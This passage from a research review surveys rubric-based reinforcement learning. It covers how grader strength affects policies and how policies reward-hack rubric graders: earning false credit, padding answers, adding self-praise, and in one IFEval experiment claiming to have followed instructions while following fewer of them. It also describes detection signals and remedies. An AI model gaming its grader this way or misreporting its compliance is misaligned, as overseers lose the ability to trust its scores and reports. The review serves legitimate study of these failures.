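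Training starts with one criterion and adds others at regular intervals. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. In tests with a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to change the target before the policy learns to exploit it.

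The method relies on the generation–verification gap that Motwani and colleagues measured in short fiction. The gap appeared even when a model chose between only two of its own stories, and it grew when the model had more stories to choose from. It was also larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B.

Motwani and colleagues then trained the 4B model. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the trained model surpassed its grader in answering ability, but it covers only short fiction. The trained model was still weaker than larger ones. Training raised its win rate against the untrained 8B model from 12% to 40%, which is still below half.

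For medicine, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model on HealthBench, using 13 general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each conversation. The table shows how much higher the trained model scored than the untrained one. The consensus subset contains only criteria that several physicians had validated.

| Training method | Full HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, all criteria from the start | +8.3% | +7.5% |
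| Separate rubric for each conversation | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| General criteria added gradually, answers scored singly | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| General criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Comparing answers in pairs made little difference here. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check than literary ones, so scoring each answer separately already ranks them well. Adding the criteria gradually helped much more than comparing pairs.

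A general criterion, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment it suggests, doesn't include the side effects themselves. The policy therefore can't have learned the facts of each case from the rubric, as it might from one that includes the right dose. It must have made better use of medical knowledge it already had, or learned the kind of answer that HealthBench rewards. The second is a real possibility because the researchers based the 13 criteria on HealthBench's own rubrics. It could also explain why general criteria did so well here, even though Gunjal and colleagues found them worse than criteria written for each prompt.

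The HealthBench results support the claim about answering ability less strongly than the story results do, because no doctors compared the answers. Neither experiment shows improvements the grader could not detect, or a policy that surpassed the people whose criteria it learned from.

### Do weaker graders train worse policies?

A model that grades itself starts out equal to its grader, so self-grading cannot show what happens when the grader is weaker than the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained the same policies with a small grader, Qwen2.5-3B, and a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, using separate policies for medicine and science. A still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the policies on two tests in each field.

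They also varied whether the grader explained its reasoning about a criterion before or after giving a verdict. The table shows scores on HealthBench, followed by the average over all four tests.

| Policy | Grader | HealthBench: explanation first / verdict first | Four tests: explanation first / verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3B | 0.140 / 0.153 | 0.270 / 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20B | 0.158 / 0.160 | 0.289 / 0.286 |
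| Qwen3-1.7B | 3B | 0.260 / 0.261 | 0.412 / 0.421 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20B | 0.261 / 0.261 | 0.415 / 0.420 |

When the graders wrote an explanation before scoring, Qwen3-1.7B reached practically the same HealthBench score with either grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.018 higher with the larger grader. That difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but Qwen2.5-1.5B also did better with the larger grader on the other three tests, so the advantage is probably real.

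The large grader lost this advantage when both graders gave their verdict before their explanation. Policies trained with the small grader were then slightly better on average over the four tests, and the large grader benefited little from the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write a mistaken explanation and then base its verdict on it. The large grader's advantage was more consistent when both graders explained first and rated each criterion from 0 to 10. Policies trained with it were then better in all eight comparisons, perhaps because a weak grader cannot use a finer scale as well.

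These results suggest that a grader's size matters less than how it is used, at least for very small policies. They don't show that either policy surpassed its grader, because Zhang and colleagues did not score the graders' own answers. Qwen2.5-3B is older than Qwen3-1.7B and may well write worse answers despite being larger. If so, this would be one of the few examples of a weaker model training a stronger one with rubrics.

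*QUBRIC*, a recent paper by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, also varies the grader but doesn't settle the question. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of three graders: Qwen3-32B, the much larger Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting policies were similar in quality, including on a test of legal tasks, and all were substantially better than the starting policy. They conclude that a grader's reliability in applying a rubric matters more than its general ability. However, even the weakest grader was probably not weaker than the policy, since it was the same size and from a newer generation.

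Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of five graders, all larger or commercial models. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the grader. Combining two graders raised the score to 0.364 when the researchers gave more weight to confident verdicts and ignored answers on which the graders strongly disagreed. Averaging two graders' scores produced only 0.307, less than the better grader achieved alone. A policy can therefore learn more from two graders than from either one, but only if the method handles their disagreements well.

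Much smaller graders can work if they are specialised. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training with a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier as the grader raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. The score was 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter grader, which took more than ten times as long. The classifier only produces verdicts, so it has no answers for the policy to surpass, but the result is further evidence that a grader doesn't need to write good answers to be useful.

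*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is closer to the missing test. It trains Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, using graders of differing accuracy, and concludes that training is robust to grading errors. One of the graders, Qwen3-8B, is also the largest policy, so using it to grade that policy is another case of self-grading.

Experiments in expert fields where the grader is clearly weaker than the starting policy are therefore very rare, and none of them compares the grader's own answers with those of the policy it trained. A direct test could use a strong medical model as the starting policy and a grader whose own answers doctors rate as clearly worse. Researchers would train one copy of the policy with this grader and another with a strong grader, using the same rubrics. Doctors who had not seen the rubrics would then compare answers from both trained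 copies, the starting policy, and the weak grader.

The comparison with the starting policy would show whether training with the weak grader had improved the policy, and the comparison between the two trained copies would show how much performance was lost because the grader was weak. The main obstacle is probably expense. Goel and colleagues needed 225 hours of expert time to compare just two models, and their win-rate estimate still had a margin of error of about 5 points.

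## When do gains under a rubric grader stop being real?

In expert fields, there is no answer key to show when a policy's answers have peaked in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues instead tracked the scores from their panel of three frontier models alongside those from the training grader.

### Where the two scores separate

The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The table compares the two graders' verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority vote.

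| Field | Grader | Agreement | False credit | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the share of unmet criteria that a grader accepts. If the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria, which is close to the panel's scores, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted roughly 15% of the unmet medical criteria and 28% of the unmet science criteria, compared with roughly 7% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

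Every 25 steps, the panel and the training grader applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the grader newly credits the criterion, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

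With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

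The rate can be high without the policy getting worse. A grader that makes random errors will sometimes accept an unmet criterion it rejected earlier, even if the policy has not changed. The rate also rises when real improvements become rarer, though false credit may be no more common than before. The panel's scores are more direct evidence of whether the policy is getting worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training grader's scores kept rising.

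HealthBench, with its physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar picture of the two medical runs.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weaker grader lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, but still finished well above its starting score. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached a higher peak and then levelled off. Each configuration had only one run, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

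These runs mainly show that grading accuracy affects how far training can go. The policy's writing ability was not the main limit. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical prompts, about twice its best score after training without the rubric in view. The results do not show a weak model failing to train a stronger one, because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, may well write better medical answers than the 7B policy. Mahmoud and colleagues did not score GPT-4o-mini's answers, but if they are better, the results show that a policy can exploit a grader that answers better than it does.

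The panel is also an imperfect standard. Measured against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, and the panel members had 79.7 to 80.9. The two graders differed by only about 4 points, but their exploitation rates differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so its low exploitation rate may be partly due to strong models giving similar verdicts.

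### What earns false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the training grader's explanation with the panel's in 53,447 cases of false credit. A smaller model then sorted the causes into three main kinds, which the acidosis rubric can illustrate:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The grader gives full credit for part of a compound criterion, such as using the patient's weight but not his blood values.
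- **Unstated content (35%).** The grader fills in something the answer leaves out. An answer might recommend 150 mEq without a reason and still get credit for explaining why a partial correction comes first.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer covers the right topic but does not make the required claim. "Give bicarbonate cautiously" might pass as a recommendation of 150 mEq.

GPT-4o-mini gave false credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the causes of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both and hardly changed during training. The policy here seems to have produced more and more answers that a careless grader would accept, whereas in the competition mathematics experiment the policy learned to write approving comments as if it were the grader.

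*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much of this credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but an answer that only mentioned regional differences still got the credit.

In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, as a control, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content reduced credit by only 11 points more than deleting the general statements. GPT-5.5 may have left some relevant content behind,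 which would make the graders look worse than they are. But if the figures are even roughly right, a policy can often omit required content, such as a question about where the patient lives, without losing any reward.

### Making the grader look for evidence

Fan and Yoon respond by having the grader give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion. These measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. An answer that contains no question about the patient's location should then get zero for that criterion, even if the grader tends to score generously.

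The full method also revises the rubric, adjusts its weights and tests whether a small model can answer factual questions from the policy's text. Qwen3-4B trained with this method scored 13.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench's Hard subset, compared with 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 8.8 before training. Without the evidence checks, it scored 11.8, so the checks account for about half of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. This suggests that they raise the level training can reach.

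On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, the method beat ordinary GRPO by between 6 and 20 points across three policies. Most of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline, because Dr. GRPO, a modified version of the algorithm, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the full method without any of the method's additions. Each configuration had one run.

A grader can also collect evidence by running code. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a 4-billion-parameter grader that writes short programs to check counts, formats and arithmetic. In one test, an answer had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One candidate answer had 16 and the other had 13. Their grader counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six attempts, while an 8-billion-parameter grader that only read the answers chose wrongly in all six.

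This difference carried over to training. The table shows a 7B policy's results on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Grader | All instructions followed | Answers that claim compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1% | 1 of 541 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B, reads only | 63.4% | 56 of 541 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, reads only | 75.0% | 1 of 541 |
| 4B grader with code | 76.0% | at most 2 of 541 |

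The policy trained with Rubric-ARM-8B learned to write that it had followed the instructions while following fewer of them. A grader that counts words with a program does not rely on such claims. But the programs do not explain the whole difference, because Rubric-RM-8B also avoided this failure without running code, and the systems differ in how they write rubrics and compare answers.

Code raises the limit only for criteria that a computer can check. In the acidosis case, a program can confirm that $65\times40\times0.3=780$, but it cannot determine from the text whether giving 780 mEq in four hours is safe. Most medical and scientific criteria are like the safety question.

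### How a policy finds a weakness

In ordinary training, a grader's weaknesses are mixed together and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. To study this directly, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known weakness at a time:

$$\text{reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b$$

The clean score came from an ordinary rubric grader and stood in for true quality. A second grader set $b$ to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and Qwen3.5-27B did all the grading.

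The researchers tested each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score fell or stopped rising. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. In the other two runs, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature in that setting. A run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

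The policy exploited a weakness sooner when the feature involved tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words, which were exploited from step 116, 0.86 for the layout, exploited from step 301, and 0.53 for self-praise, exploited from step 478. If the pattern holds more widely, policies will first find the weaknesses that resemble good practice. Giving too much credit for thoroughness may be one of them.

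The damage depended on which feature the policy exploited. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The policy that exploited the chosen words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited the blessings scored 43.2, both slightly above the untrained policy, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. A fixed bonus for a single feature is cruder than most real grading errors, so these runs are better evidence of how exploitation can develop than of how common it is.

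### Stopping near the peak

If a developer cannot remove a weakness, the next best thing is to stop before the policy exploits it much. Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models would show when to stop, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view:

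1. The current policy reads a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The same policy calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer with the rubric, and how likely without it.
3. The gap is the average difference between the two log-probabilities per token.

If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$, the gap is the average of

$$\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,\text{rubric})$$

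over prompts $x$ and answers. It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is coming to write unaided what it would write if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked left the panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, while stopping at the training grader's highest score left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

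The signal preserves the peak without raising it, and the amount saved is modest compared with the roughly 13 points that training had added to the 7B policy's panel score. A more serious limitation is that the signal uses an answer written to satisfy the rubric as its ideal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so the signal did not reveal the problems that the rubric itself caused.

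### When satisfying the rubric makes answers worse

Mahmoud and colleagues found those problems by asking the panel of three models to compare answers from before and after training, both with and without the rubrics. They used the medical policy trained with the stronger grader, so false credit was relatively rare. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

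| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for required content, and only 9% to criteria against errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of required-content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied of the criteria against errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the earlier finding that graders that check only recall teach a policy to cite irrelevant features.

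A better grader reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini, overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

The claim that training made the answers worse overall depends on the judges' instructions, which told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. In *Eat Your Precision*, one policy beat the untrained model on 14.3% of medical prompts under these instructions, but on 65.2% under different ones. That policy had a different reward, so the figures do not overturn the result, but they show that the preference for the untrained model may not be robust. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also find that high scores from a stronger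 judge need not mean better answers.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence of the loss of factual accuracy. In that study, a language model extracted and checked the medical claims in a 7B policy's HealthBench answers. After training with GPT-4o-mini, the number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that were false rose from 30.5% to 45.1%. False claims per answer therefore rose from roughly 5 to 17, and true claims from about 11 to 21, so the longer answers also contained more useful information.

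### Making unnecessary content costly

A developer can reduce this incentive by rewarding precision as well as coverage. In *Eat Your Precision*, the grader splits an answer into pieces of about one sentence and judges whether each is factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides that equally among the sentences that address the criterion. If five sentences repeat the same point, each earns only a fifth of the credit. Sentences with too little total credit count as unnecessary.

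Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall $R$ is the ordinary rubric reward. The new reward is a weighted form of the $F_1$ score:

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. Suppose a long answer has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.4, while a shorter one has 0.8 for both. The ordinary reward favours the long answer by 0.9 to 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the new reward favours the shorter one by 0.80 to 0.55.

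The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the RubricHub medical prompts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader, then used GPT-5.4 to evaluate the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
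| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Precision and recall, $\beta=1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Two general criteria, that answers be correct and free of padding, had almost no effect. They probably made up too little of the total reward, and a grader can easily mark them as met for a long answer that is mostly sound. Judging every sentence worked much better. With $\beta=1.25$, recall reached 35.8%, the same as with the ordinary reward, and precision was still 49.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with the ordinary reward to 74.1% with $\beta=1$, with almost the same recall.

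This remedy raises the limit because the policy no longer has to add doubtful material to earn more reward. But it relies on the grader's own knowledge, which ordinary rubric grading tries to avoid. A rubric can specify that 150 mEq is the right dose, but it cannot list every other claim an answer might make and whether each is true. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the best overall of the study's five candidate graders, yet its judgements correlated with those of frontier models at only 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.53 for necessity. A much weaker grader might fail to penalise convincing errors.

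### Rubrics that change during training

Another remedy is to update the rubric as the policy changes, so that it keeps separating good answers from better ones. A developer can add criteria during training, as in online rubric elicitation, or train a model to write better rubrics.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B to do both jobs, with a frozen Qwen3-1.7B as the grader. Their method works as follows:

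1. The model writes a rubric for a prompt and then eight answers, which the grader scores.
2. If the scores differ enough, the model learns from them as usual.
3. If the answers vary but their scores hardly do, the method stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a case where the rubric failed.
4. When too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, training switches to rubric writing. A new rubric earns more reward if it widens the difference between two stored answers.
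5. When the rubrics stop improving, the model returns to answering.

An earlier method alternated between the two jobs on a fixed schedule. When the researchers reproduced it, the share of groups with exactly equal scores stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Under the new method, the share was 24.5% overall and did not keep rising.

The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with known answers, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 70.1 for unchanging rubrics that Qwen3-8B wrote. The grader was much smaller than the policy, but the comparison omits the untrained policy, so it does not show how much training with this grader improved it. The 1.7B grader also remained a limit, scoring 49.2 when it used the rubrics to choose between answers on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while GPT-5.4 scored 65.7 with the same rubrics.

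A rubric writer that learns this way can also entrench the old rubric's mistakes. It is rewarded when its new rubric ranks the stored answers in the same order as the old one, but by wider margins. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, the writer learns to widen that gap. The method adds no outside knowledge to correct the order, so it mainly delays the point at which the scores stop being informative.

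Fan and Yoon do use outside judgement. Their method accepts a new wording only if it brings the grader's verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, more than removing the evidence checks did. This is better evidence that changing a rubric can raise the limit.

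The timing of the rubric changes seems to matter too. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh policy with the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0, below the 10.6 that ordinary GRPO reached with the original rubric. The final rubric had adapted to the errors of a policy late in training, which may be the wrong emphasis early in training.

### Training without a grader

A more radical remedy is to remove the grader and let the policy learn from the rubric directly. Rezaei and colleagues do this with two copies of the starting model. The student sees only the prompt, while the teacher also sees the rubric and does not change during training. The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares the two models' probabilities for what comes next. It then adjusts the student to reduce

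$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,R,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is the teacher, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the student is about to write the first dose for the acidosis patient. It may favour 780 mEq, but a teacher with the rubric line "recommends about 150 mEq" in its prompt should favour 150, and training moves the student towards that answer. A grader's reward could teach this only if the student sometimes wrote 150 by itself, so self-distillation can pass on the rubric author's knowledge more directly.

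With four policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method did about as well as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The method avoided about a million grader calls in the medical runs. In the audit of medical claims, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 35.1%, compared with 45.1% under GRPO. Training had no grader to exploit, which reduced the incentive to pad answers, but the policy could still learn to overproduce content if the rubric led the teacher to do so.

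The quality of the teacher's answers is now the limit. Untrained models scored 43 to 46 points higher on medical prompts when they could see the rubric, but the students recovered only about 20% of that improvement, and 11% in science. The rest presumably depends partly on facts about individual prompts that a student cannot infer from other prompts. A better grader can still be worth using. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, GRPO matched self-distillation on medical prompts and beat it on science prompts, 39.2% to 35.9%.
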